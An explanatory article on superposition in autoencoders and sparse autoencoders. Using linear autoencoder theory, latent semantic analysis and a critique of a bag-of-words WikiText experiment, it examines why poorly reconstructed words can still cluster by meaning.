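# Partially reconstructed features in autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, and why they can still cluster by meaning

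## Features, autoencoders and the R-squared of a single feature

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The input passes through a hidden layer, and if that layer is narrower than the input, the network has to compress the input. When the layer can't hold all the information, the network reconstructs some parts of the input accurately and others hardly at all.

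In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder on records of which words occur in passages of text. Words that it reconstructed poorly (an R-squared below 0.3, a score explained later) still lay close to other words on the same subject, which suggests that poorly reconstructed features are not entirely lost. The result is relevant to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal parts. Researchers in that field use autoencoders both as miniature models of how a network stores information and as tools for reading what a large network has stored.

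### Features and their directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as the presence of the word "Christmas" or of a dog in a photograph. A more precise definition is hard to give. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It used the last of these but warned against settling on a definition too early. Word data mostly avoids this difficulty, because the experimenters choose the features, one per word.

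Many networks seem to store features as directions. The hidden layer holds a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Each feature i has a vector wᵢ in that space, its feature direction, and the hidden state is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

If "Christmas" and "snow" both occur in a passage, the network adds the "Christmas" vector to the "snow" vector.

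Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two such directions align. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, not their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, two at right angles have 0, and two in opposite directions have −1. A semantic cluster is a group of features that share a subject and whose directions have high cosine similarity to one another.

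### More features than dimensions

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. A network with two hidden dimensions can therefore represent two features without overlap, but a third has to overlap with at least one of them. Representing more features than the network has dimensions is called superposition.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the case of three features in a plane. The features' directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the hidden state with that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

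Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 1. The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, the ReLU removes the two negative ones, and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two features are both active with value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right two features at half their original values. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the hidden state is zero. The hidden state is also zero when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

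Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active together. If each is independently active in 5% of inputs, two or more are active together in about 0.7% of inputs, but if each is active in half of inputs, that rises to 50%. This is why the literature emphasizes sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is active. Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement in a plane for three equally important and equally sparse features is an equilateral triangle. Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

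Interference is what other active features add to a feature's reading. In the triangle, it is harmful unless the ReLU removes it. Prieto and colleagues' main point is that interference can also help, which they call constructive interference. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas" when it is present. This makes the reading less accurate in a passage about December football fixtures but more accurate in one about the holidays. If the two words occur together often enough, the improvement can outweigh the error.

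### Two kinds of autoencoder

The bottleneck autoencoder is the miniature model. Its input is a list of feature values, f, that the experimenter already knows. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, squeezes the list into a hidden state with fewer dimensions. The same matrix, transposed, expands it again, and the network then adds an offset b for each feature and applies a ReLU:

reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

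For a single feature, the ReLU's input in this formula is the sum of three terms. The first is the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. The second is the interference, which is the sum of all other active features' values, each weighted by the dot product of its direction with this feature's direction. The third is the offset, which can cancel small amounts of unwanted interference when it is negative.

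Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features in another model's activations, x, such as the numbers a language model computes at one of its layers for each piece of text. Nobody has a list of those features. The SAE's encoder turns x into a list, z, that is much longer than x and has zeros in nearly every entry. Each entry belongs to a latent, a learned unit with its own direction, and the decoder rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the few active latents. Researchers hope each latent will match one feature of the language model, but the SAE is trained only to reconstruct x accurately from few latents.

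| | Bottleneck autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Known feature values, f | Activations of another model, x, with unknown features |
| Hidden layer | Fewer dimensions than features | More latents than x has dimensions, nearly all at zero |
| Output | An estimate of every feature value | An estimate of x |
| Loss | Squared error on the feature values | Squared error on the activations, plus a penalty on active latents or a fixed limit on their number |
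| Typical size | 10,000 words into 200, 800 or 1,000 dimensions | 2,304 dimensions into 73,728 latents, or 4,096 into 131,072 |

The bottleneck sizes in the table come from Prieto and colleagues. The SAE sizes come from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), who trained SAEs on the openly available language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents for every dimension of the activations. An early dictionary, from Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023), was much smaller and decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

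The finding about poorly reconstructed words comes from a bottleneck autoencoder, not an SAE. In the bottleneck network, every word has a direction by construction, namely its column of W, however badly the network reconstructs the word. An SAE has no column assigned to each true feature, so it may have no latent at all for a feature it misses. In that case there is no direction to check for clustering.

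### Scoring one feature

The R-squared of a feature, written R², compares the error of the reconstruction with how much the feature varies in the first place:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance)

For example, a word that occurs in two of ten passages has a value of 1 in those two and 0 in the other eight, so its mean is 0.2 and its variance is 0.16. The table gives the score for five possible reconstructions.

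| Output where the word is present | Output where it is absent | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.25 |

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A score of 0 means that the network does no better than always guessing the word's average, here 0.2, and a negative score means that it does worse. In the last row, the network drops the word and always outputs zero, which gives a score of −0.25. When the network ignores a rarer word in this way, the score is closer to zero. For a word that occurs in one passage out of a thousand, it would be about −0.001.

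The middle row has a poor R² of 0.2, but the output is 0.2 whenever the word is present and 0 whenever it is absent, so a cut-off at 0.1 would detect the word without error. Outputs that are too small and outputs on the wrong inputs both lower R², so we can't tell from a low score alone which has happened.

The score also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues give an example with two independent features in a single dimension, where the hidden state is the first feature's value minus the second's. A ReLU decoder decodes positive numbers as the first feature and negative numbers as the second, and it fails only when both are active. If each feature is active in 5% of inputs, both score about 0.95. With the best linear decoder, they score 0.5 from the same hidden state, however rare the features are. An R² therefore describes a feature together with a decoder and a dataset, and a bad score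 can be due to the decoder.

Prieto and colleagues define superposition more strictly than most. The directions must overlap, and some decoder must recover every feature in the set with an R² close to 1. A word with an R² below 0.3 under the network's own decoder falls well short of that. It might still qualify, because the definition allows any decoder, but until someone finds one that works, it is safer to call the word "partially reconstructed" than "in superposition".

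### Principal components

Features that tend to occur together also tend to vary together, and principal components describe this shared variation. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If two words always appear in the same passages, all of their variation lies along one line, from "neither" to "both", so a single number is enough to describe the pair. Real words match less closely, but a modest number of components can still capture much of the variation in thousands of words. A component usually mixes many words, so a network that stores only the leading components (the best a purely linear autoencoder can do) has no dimension reserved for any one word.

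### Scores for a whole autoencoder

Researchers who train SAEs usually report explained variance. Its formula has the same form as the R² of a single feature, but it adds up the squared error over all dimensions of the activations and divides by their total variance. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark for SAEs on artificial data, uses R² for this total as well. An R² of 0.7 for an SAE therefore describes how well it reconstructs the activations as a whole, not how well it reconstructs a single feature such as the word "Christmas".

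The total explained variance can be high even when one feature has an R² of 0. Suppose a bottleneck autoencoder reconstructs ten words. Nine common words each occur in half of all passages, which gives each a variance of 0.25. The tenth occurs in 1% of passages and has a variance of about 0.01. If the network reconstructs the nine common words with an R² of 0.9 and the rare one with an R² of 0, the explained variance over all ten words is 0.896. If it reconstructed the rare word perfectly, the total would rise only to 0.900. Here the total is an average of the individual R² scores weighted by variance, and the rare word has less than half a percent of the weight.

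Rare features contribute little to an SAE's total explained variance, although that total is not exactly an average over features, because the dimensions of the activations are not themselves features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, most of them rarely active, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

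They judged whether each true feature was recovered by finding the latent with the closest direction and recording the cosine similarity between the two. This score measures only direction, so it can be high even when the latent activates in the wrong places or at the wrong strength. Either fault would lower R², which compares values. Cosine similarity also needs a baseline, because the search picks the best match from thousands of latents. In this experiment's 100-dimensional space, the best of 3,200 random directions will typically have a cosine similarity of about a third with any given feature.

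Computing the cosine score requires a feature's true direction, and computing the per-feature R² requires its true values. Artificial data provide both, and a bottleneck autoencoder trained on words has the true values in its input. For an SAE trained on a real language model, explained variance is the only one of the three measures that researchers can compute without first deciding what the features are.

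## The linear autoencoder: projection onto principal components

Without its ReLU, the bottleneck autoencoder becomes a linear model:

reconstruction = WᵀWf + b

The linear autoencoder has an exact solution, which lets us calculate the direction and R² of every feature from the statistics of the data, without training a network. It is also the simplest model in which a feature can have a low R² and still point in a sensible direction.

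### The best linear solution

The solution depends on the data mainly through the covariance matrix, Σ, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. Covariance measures how much two features vary together. The principal components u₁, u₂, … are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the data along component k. Each component has one entry per feature, and uₖᵢ is the loading of feature i on component k.

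Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the best linear autoencoder with m hidden units projects its input onto the first m principal components. When the encoder and decoder share one matrix, as they do here, the result reads

WᵀW = P = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + uₘuₘᵀ

A linear network with m hidden units can only output points in an m-dimensional subspace. In any such subspace, the point closest to the input is the input's perpendicular projection, so the network minimizes its error by projecting. The squared error is then the variance outside the subspace, which is smallest when the subspace is spanned by the m components with the largest eigenvalues. The offset b only restores the part of the average that the projection removes, so from here on f stands for each feature's deviation from its average.

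Baldi and Hornik also showed that every local minimum of the error is a global minimum. The error has other stationary points, such as a projection onto the first and third components instead of the first and second, but these are all saddle points, where some small change to the weights lowers the error.

The theorem fixes P but doesn't completely fix W. When the encoder and decoder share a matrix, rotating the hidden space changes neither P nor the angles between feature directions. Baldi and Hornik's network has separate encoder and decoder matrices, so its hidden space can stretch as well as rotate. Stretching changes most angles, but two features that point in exactly the same direction still do so afterward.

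### Why a low R² need not mean a wrong direction

The score of an input on component k, written sₖ, is the input's position along that component. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, and sₖ has variance λₖ. Each feature is a weighted sum of all the scores, with its loadings as the weights:

fᵢ = u₁ᵢs₁ + u₂ᵢs₂ + u₃ᵢs₃ + …

The autoencoder keeps the first m terms of this sum and drops the others. Because the scores are uncorrelated, the variances of the terms add up, and the R² of the feature is the share of its variance, σᵢ², that the kept terms account for:

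Rᵢ² = (λ₁u₁ᵢ² + … + λₘuₘᵢ²) / σᵢ²

The covariance between feature i and the score sₖ is λₖuₖᵢ. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, σᵢ and √λₖ, gives their correlation, rᵢₖ = √λₖ uₖᵢ / σᵢ. The square of this correlation is exactly the k-th term in the formula above, so

Rᵢ² = rᵢ₁² + rᵢ₂² + … + rᵢₘ²

In other words, a feature's R² is the sum of its squared correlations with the m component scores.

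Apart from a rotation shared by all features, a feature's direction is the vector of its loadings, wᵢ = (u₁ᵢ, …, uₘᵢ). Where this vector points depends only on the proportions of the loadings. Suppose two features have equal variances, and one has loadings of (0.4, 0.2) on two components while the other has (0.04, 0.02). The first feature's R² is a hundred times the second's, yet their cosine similarity is 1.

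The two features differ in the lengths of their vectors, which cosine similarity ignores. In this model, the squared length of wᵢ is the weight that a feature has in its own reconstruction. As Prieto and colleagues point out, the squared lengths of all the features add up to m, so in a linear autoencoder with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions they would average 0.02. For a typical word to be reconstructed near its true value, nearly all of the contribution has to come from other words.

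### Two topics of ten words

In a small example, the vocabulary has twenty words, ten on each of two topics. Each word has a variance of 1. Words on the same topic have a correlation of 0.2, and words on different topics are uncorrelated. The autoencoder has two hidden dimensions.

The first two principal components are the two topics. Each has a loading of 1/√10, or about 0.316, on its topic's ten words and 0 on the other ten. The variance along each is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The other eighteen components contrast some words with others on the same topic, and the variance along each is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

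With the two topic components, the entry of P for two words on the same topic is 0.316 × 0.316 = 0.1. The diagonal entries, which are the squared lengths, are also 0.1, and the entries for words on different topics are 0. The network therefore replaces each word's value with the average over its topic.

Every word has an R² of 2.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The word's own value contributes 0.10 of this, and interference from the other nine words on its topic contributes 9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.18. The cosine similarity is 0.1/0.1 = 1 between words on the same topic and 0 between words on different topics. The words therefore cluster perfectly by topic, although the network recovers only 28% of each word's variance.

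A one-hot test measures how well the network reconstructs a feature without help from any other. In this test, one word rises by 1 above its average while all the others stay at theirs. Its reconstruction rises by only 0.1, and so does that of each of the other nine words on its topic. The hidden state is the same whichever of the ten words rises, so no decoder could tell which one it was. If all ten rise by 1 together, each reconstruction rises by exactly 1, with 0.1 from the word itself and 0.9 from constructive interference by the other nine.

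The two topic averages recover 5.6 of the 20 units of variance. Using the two dimensions to store one word from each topic perfectly would recover only 2 units. A separate decoder that estimated the other eighteen words from the two stored ones would raise that total to 2.72.

Adding dimensions improves the reconstruction and makes the clusters disappear. After the first two, all the components have the same variance, so many solutions are equally good. The table gives the values for solutions that divide the extra dimensions equally between the topics and among the words of each topic.

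| Hidden dimensions | R² of each word | Squared length | Average cosine similarity within a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With twenty dimensions, each word has a direction at right angles to all the others, so the feature directions no longer reflect the correlations between words that are still in the data. In this example, the clusters are tightest when reconstruction is worst.

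That isn't a general law, because R² also depends on how strongly the words correlate. If n words share one direction and each pair has correlation ρ, the R² of each word is

R² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

For ten words, this gives 0.28 when ρ is 0.2, 0.55 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when the words always rise and fall together. The best two-dimensional solution has the same directions and lengths in all three cases, so nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the network reconstructs these words badly or perfectly. Prieto and colleagues' mathematics is cleanest in the last case, because the projection loses nothing and all interference is constructive when the data vary along no more than m components.

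### Frequent words, rare words and unrelated words

Real words differ in frequency, and this matters because the network keeps the components with the most variance. A word that occurs in a fraction q of passages has a variance of q(1 − q), so a rare word varies much less than a common one. If a topic has ten words that each occur in 1% of passages and correlate at 0.2, the variance along its component is about 0.028. It would be only about 0.1 even if the ten words always occurred together. A single word that occurs in half of all passages has a variance of 0.25, so the network would give that word a dimension before this topic, even if the word were unrelated to any other.

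A rare word can still get a vector that reflects its meaning if it tends to occur with more frequent words. Suppose we add to the two-topic example a word that occurs in 1% of passages, has a correlation of 0.3 with the score of the first topic, and is unrelated to the second. Its variance is so small that it hardly changes the components, and its R² is 0.3² = 0.09. Its loading on the first component is about 0.018, compared with 0.316 for the original words, and its loading on the second is 0. Its vector is therefore very short but points in exactly the same direction as the vectors of the other words on the first topic. If the word also had a correlation of 0.1 with the second topic, its R² would be 0.10, and its vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of the words on the first topic and 0.32 with those on the second. The direction reflects how the word's associations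 divide between the topics, even though the network recovers only a tenth of the word's variance.

For words coded as present or absent, the loading has a simple interpretation. The covariance between such a word and a component score is q times the average score of the passages that contain the word, and dividing by λₖ gives the loading:

uₖᵢ = q × (average of sₖ over passages with the word) / λₖ

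So the direction of a word depends on where its passages lie, on average, along the components. Its frequency multiplies every loading by the same factor, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. R² does depend on frequency. With the average scores in standard deviations, it equals q/(1 − q) times the sum of their squares. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 means that passages with the rare word lie about three standard deviations above average on the first topic. A word that occurs in 0.1% of passages, but in the same kind of passage, would have the same direction and an R² of 0.009. A rare word will therefore have a low R² in a linear model, even when its subject is very distinctive, unless it has a component largely to itself.

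A word that correlates with nothing has loadings of 0 and an R² of 0, so its vector has length zero and no direction. In a finite dataset, however, chance correlations will give the word a tiny vector with a direction, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. In the two-dimensional example, a random direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one of the two topics almost 30% of the time, so an unrelated word could easily appear to belong to a cluster. This is much less likely in 200 dimensions, where the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one is typically only about 0.07 in size.

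Chance also affects rare words that do have a subject, because the network has to learn the average position of their passages from a few examples. With n examples, the error in each coordinate is about 1/√n standard deviations. Over m dimensions, these errors combine into a vector of length √(m/n). If the true position is three standard deviations from the average, and all components have equal variance, the cosine similarity between the learned direction and the true one is roughly 3/√(9 + m/n). In 200 dimensions, this comes to 0.69 with 20 examples, 0.95 with 200 and 0.99 with 2,000. In two dimensions, 20 examples are enough to reach 0.99. Prieto and colleagues mention the related limitation that interference will help less on new text whose correlations differ from those in the training sample.

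A low R² can therefore occur with an accurate direction, an inaccurate one or no direction at all. In a linear model, correlations with the component scores can distinguish these cases if there are enough examples to estimate them.

### Latent semantic analysis

The idea that a heavily compressed representation can group words by meaning is much older than the recent work on superposition. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) wanted to improve document search, where a query may use different words from the documents it should find. They started with a table of which terms occur in which documents and reduced it to about 100 dimensions by singular value decomposition, a method closely related to principal component analysis that also works on rectangular tables. They then represented both documents and queries as vectors in this reduced space.

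In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) tested whether the same method could learn what words mean. They used 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students, taking up to 2,000 characters from each of 30,473 articles. Their table had one column per article and one row for each of the 60,768 words that occurred in at least two samples. The method ignored word order, so its input was much like the word data that Prieto and colleagues used.

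Before the decomposition, Landauer and Dumais replaced each count with the logarithm of one plus the count and divided it by the word's entropy, a measure of how evenly the word spreads over the articles. This weighting counteracts the advantage of frequent words. A word that occurs once in each of 10,000 articles has about 13 times the entropy of a word that occurs once in each of two, so each of its entries gets about a thirteenth of the weight. An autoencoder trained with plain squared error on word presence lacks this correction.

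They then kept about 300 dimensions and gave the model 80 questions from the synonym section of the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Each question has a target word and four alternatives, and the model's answer was the alternative whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the target's. Landauer and Dumais gave the model a quarter of a point, as if it had guessed, for each of the six questions whose target or correct answer didn't occur in the encyclopedia. The model scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4%. Applicants to US colleges who came from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 51.6.

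The comparison between different numbers of dimensions is more relevant here. These scores are corrected for guessing, so that random answers would score 0%.

| Dimensions kept | Score, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 13% |
| Around 300 | 45–53% |
| All (no reduction) | 16% |

Discarding most of the dimensions roughly tripled the score. Landauer and Dumais attribute this to direct co-occurrence being a poor guide to similarity. Writers tend to choose one of two synonyms, such as "overweight" and "corpulent", so the two may seldom appear in the same passage even though they appear alongside the same other words. In the full table, their rows have little in common. A reduced space cannot preserve every difference between them, and the other words they both appear with give them similar vectors. With only two or three dimensions, however, many unrelated words also have to share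 directions.

Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005) noted in *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy* that a test of only 80 questions leaves the statistical significance of results in doubt, and they built a replacement with thousands. A score near 64% on 80 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is too large to compare, say, 200 and 300 dimensions. Landauer and Dumais also found the best number of dimensions by trying many on the same 80 questions. Neither problem is likely to explain the main result, because a corrected score of 16% corresponds to about 30 correct answers, over 20 fewer than the best model gave.

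Latent semantic analysis differs slightly from the linear autoencoder. Its unreduced word vectors are rows of the data table, so they keep whatever similarity the words have in the data, whereas an autoencoder with a dimension for every word makes all directions perpendicular. In the two-topic example, comparing words by their rows would give those on the same topic a cosine similarity of 0.2 without any reduction and 1 after a reduction to two dimensions. Landauer and Dumais's experiment shows that a representation can capture meaning better as it discards variance. However, they didn't report how well the reduced space reconstructed each word, so the experiment doesn't show that the worst-reconstructed words benefited.

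They knew that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. For a passage of text, they compared the vector's direction to the passage's topic and its length to how much the passage says about that topic. They found the interpretation less obvious for a single word. The linear autoencoder offers one, because the length of a word's vector there measures how much the word's own presence counts in its reconstruction.

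### Correlated pairs in toy models

Elhage and colleagues observed a similar merging of features in a ReLU network. They trained a bottleneck autoencoder with two hidden dimensions on six artificial features in three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active or inactive together, but their values varied independently when they were active.

When the features were very sparse, the network arranged all six in a hexagon, with the two members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, the members of each pair moved closer until they shared a single direction. At high density, the solution was equivalent to principal component analysis.

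If a and b are the two features of a pair, the network in the collapsed state stores the component (a + b)/√2 and ignores (a − b)/√2. It retains how active the pair is overall, but not which feature has the higher value. Because a and b are always active together, their sum varies more than their difference, and storing the sum reduces the error more than storing either feature alone.

The formula for n words that share a direction applies here with n = 2. If the pair is active in half of all inputs and its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between a and b is 0.6. Storing their sum then gives each an R² of 0.8. Two positively correlated features that share a whole dimension always have an R² above 0.5. Scores below 0.3 require larger and more loosely related groups, such as the ten words of a topic, or features that are much rarer than the others on their direction.

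Elhage and colleagues also found that their networks placed correlated features at right angles when there was enough room, and close together when there was less. The features merged only when there was too little room for either arrangement. The two-topic example goes through similar stages in reverse as dimensions are added.

### Where the ReLU changes the solution

Baldi and Hornik's proof covers only linear units, and they expected a rigorous extension to nonlinear units to be harder. Adding a ReLU after the decoder would not help the two-topic network while the ten words of each topic shared a vector, because its hidden state contains only two averages. To tell the words apart, the network would have to give them different directions, which only increases the error in a linear network with two dimensions. A ReLU can make this separation worthwhile when few words are active at once,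 because it can remove the small amounts of interference that result. In Shi and colleagues' example of two rare features in one dimension, a ReLU nearly doubled both scores.

Prieto and colleagues compared linear and ReLU networks on twelve artificial features whose correlations form a circle, like those between the months of the year. The linear network arranged the features in a circle, as the principal components predict. The ReLU network did the same with the smallest bottlenecks, but with six to ten hidden dimensions it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

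In the linear solution, two features with a cosine similarity of −1 have opposite correlations with every component that the network keeps. But in a ReLU network, the same angle can just be an efficient way to fit two rarely active features into one dimension. Elhage and colleagues found such pairs even when all the features were independent. Prieto and colleagues attribute the clusters among their poorly reconstructed words to projection onto shared directions. Since their network has a ReLU, the linear theory makes that explanation plausible but can't establish it.

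## Words with an R-squared below 0.3 in the WikiText experiment

Earlier toy models used known features, but these were usually independent or correlated only in pairs. Prieto and colleagues wanted features that were just as easy to check but had the correlations of real data, so they used the words in Wikipedia articles. They call the setup Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS). A bag of words is a list of the words in a text, without their order.

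### The data and the network

The main experiments use WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. Prieto and colleagues divided it into records, each a line or a paragraph. They removed prepositions and common stop-words (such as "the" and "and") and kept the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. They turned each record into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a one for every vocabulary word in the record. Then they merged 20 consecutive records into one sample, in which a word has the value 1 if it occurs in any of the 20.

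If "snow" occurs once in the first record and "Christmas" five times in the twelfth, both words have the value 1 in the sample, and the network receives them as a co-occurring pair. Larger blocks produce more such pairs. Prieto and colleagues varied the block size and found that samples from larger blocks contained more active words and that fewer principal components covered 95% of the variance. Blocks of 20 records therefore favor the shared structure that makes interference constructive.

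The experiment used 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation, or 1,801,331 in total. Hugging Face lists 1,801,350 rows in the dataset's training split. A 20-row window that moves one row at a time through that split yields exactly 1,801,331 samples, whereas separate blocks of 20 rows would yield only about 90,000. The samples therefore almost certainly overlap, and each shares 19 of its 20 rows with the next.

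Prieto and colleagues don't say how they chose the validation samples. If the choice was random, about 99% of the validation samples would share 19 records with some training sample, and validation scores would be a poor measure of how the network handles new text. This leakage would raise R², so it can't explain why some words score badly. The overlapping samples also contain less independent evidence than the dataset's size suggests. A word that occurs in a single record appears in as many as 20 samples, so the accuracy of a rare word's direction depends on how many separate passages contain it, not on how many samples do.

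The network is the ReLU bottleneck autoencoder from the first section. With 200 latent dimensions, it has 50 words per dimension. Prieto and colleagues trained a separate network for each latent size, with 20 passes through the data in batches of 1,024 samples, or about 32,000 updates. They trained some networks with weight decay, which pushes all weights toward zero.

### Clusters among poorly reconstructed words

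For several latent sizes, Prieto and colleagues split the words at an R² of 0.3 and plotted the directions of the two groups separately. Words on related subjects formed visible clusters in both groups. The groups differ between sizes because more words have an R² above 0.3 as the latent size grows.

In a closer plot of the science words in the 200-dimensional network, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had their own area within the larger science cluster, although the network reconstructed many of these words only partially. The plot includes words on both sides of the 0.3 threshold, so it doesn't show whether the poorly reconstructed words would form the same subgroups by themselves.

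Prieto and colleagues interpret the position of such a word as a "best guess induced by surrounding features". The network learns the main patterns of co-occurrence, represents them in a small shared subspace, and projects many words onto that subspace, including fairly uncommon ones. So a word gets a sensible position from the words it occurs with, even if the network lacks the capacity to reconstruct it.

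Prieto and colleagues observed the clusters but inferred the projection, which they call only "a natural explanation". They also suggest that the model has learned where words belong before it can represent each one accurately. Their evidence is a comparison between separate networks of different sizes, so it doesn't show in what order a single network learns positions and values during training.

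If the directions really do group by subject, the information must come from which words occur together. This part of the inference needs no further tests. The network has no access to a word's spelling or definition, since each word is just a numbered place in a list, so it can learn only how often a word occurs and which other words it occurs with. Frequency alone carries little information about subject.

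The mechanism is less certain, because two arrangements could produce the same visible clusters. The words on a topic could share a single direction, as in the linear model, or the ReLU network could give them separate directions that lie close together, as Elhage and colleagues' network did with its sparse correlated pairs. In the second case, the network would keep some information about each word.

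### What a UMAP plot shows

The 10,000 directions lie in 200 dimensions and can't be plotted directly, so Prieto and colleagues used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane. UMAP links each word to its nearest neighbors, giving closer ones more weight. Here it used 15 neighbors and measured closeness by cosine similarity. It then places the words on a plane and moves them step by step, pulling linked words together and pushing unlinked words apart. Prieto and colleagues set the minimum distance between points to 0.01, which lets neighbors almost touch and makes clusters look compact.

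Each link's weight is relative to the word's own surroundings, so a word's closest neighbor gets full weight whether their cosine similarity is 0.9 or 0.25. In 200 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the closest of 4,000 others. A plot can therefore show which words are neighbors without showing how similar their directions are. This is a serious gap because the explanation predicts that words projected onto a shared direction will have a high cosine similarity.

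In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that any clearly clustered plot made with t-SNE, an older method similar to UMAP, can come from data with strong clusters or from data with almost none. They demonstrated this by altering measurements of 2,638 cells so that the clusters became much weaker but the order of the distances stayed the same. The t-SNE plots of the original and altered data were almost indistinguishable. They also found that points far from all the others often ended up inside a cluster in the plot. If UMAP behaves similarly, a word whose direction is mostly noise could look like an ordinary member of a cluster.

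UMAP also uses random numbers, so its plots can differ between runs. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows a misleading pattern that appears in one run but not in another with the same settings. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), the clusters in some datasets change from run to run, while the plots of others are extremely stable even though they reflect noise. The same paper recalls the criticism of a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The project had published a UMAP plot colored by self-reported race, and UMAP itself had produced the plot's apparently well-defined clusters.

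These problems mainly affect how separate and compact the clusters look. They are a poor explanation for why the clusters match subjects, because UMAP receives only the directions, not the categories. If the directions were random, the words in each category would be scattered across the plot. The plots are therefore evidence that neighboring directions tend to belong to related words, but they don't measure how strong that tendency is.

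That evidence depends on the categories. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 4,000 most frequent words into categories, and Prieto and colleagues inspected and refined each category by hand. They don't say whether they had already seen the plots. If they had, their corrections might have improved the match. The categories also include verbs and proper names as well as subjects such as sports, so not every cluster consists of words with related meanings. The remaining 6,000 words, which are the rarest in the vocabulary and probably have the lowest scores, have no category, so we can't tell from the colors whether they cluster by meaning.

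The paper also doesn't specify whether Prieto and colleagues ran UMAP separately on the words above and below an R-squared of 0.3, or ran it once on all words and then hid one group. In the second case, the well-reconstructed words would have affected the positions of the poorly reconstructed ones. Two poorly reconstructed words could then appear close together because both are neighbors of a third word that the plot doesn't show.

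### Missing measurements

Prieto and colleagues give no numerical score for the clusters. One common choice is the silhouette score, which compares a word's average distance to the other words in its category, a, with its average distance to the words in the nearest other category, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

For example, if a is 0.75 and b is 1, the score is 0.25. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the word is closer to another category than to its own. However, *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* warns that the score can be poor even when a dataset has clear local structure. This could be true of the science words, because medicine and astronomy form separate subgroups, so a medical word might be far from many other words in its category.

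A simpler score would be the share of a word's 15 nearest neighbors that belong to its own category, measured in the original 200-dimensional space without UMAP. This could easily be compared with chance. If the directions were random, a word in a category with 200 of the 4,000 words would share its category with about 5% of its neighbors. Researchers could calculate the score separately for words with an R² of 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, to see whether it falls as reconstruction gets worse.

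Prieto and colleagues also don't report the number of words in each plot. The closest figures they give are for a network with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, where 522 words passed with a linear decoder and another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear one. If this test covered the whole vocabulary, the other 5,405 words fell below 0.5, but they don't report how many of them were below 0.3 or how the scores below 0.3 are distributed. The two-topic example in the previous section had perfect clusters with an R² of 0.28, so clusters among words that score 0.25 would be easy to explain. Scores of 0.01 would make the clusters more surprising, because the directions of such words could easily be noise.

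Word frequency makes the comparison between the two groups harder to interpret. The 522 words that passed with a linear decoder were the most frequent ones, and the linear model also predicts low scores for most rare words, so the split at 0.3 may be close to a split between common and rare words. Rare words often belong to a single specialized subject, so they might cluster well because their contexts are distinctive, regardless of how well the network reconstructs them. Prieto and colleagues don't compare words of similar frequency on both sides of the threshold, which would be needed to separate the effect of frequency from that of reconstruction quality.

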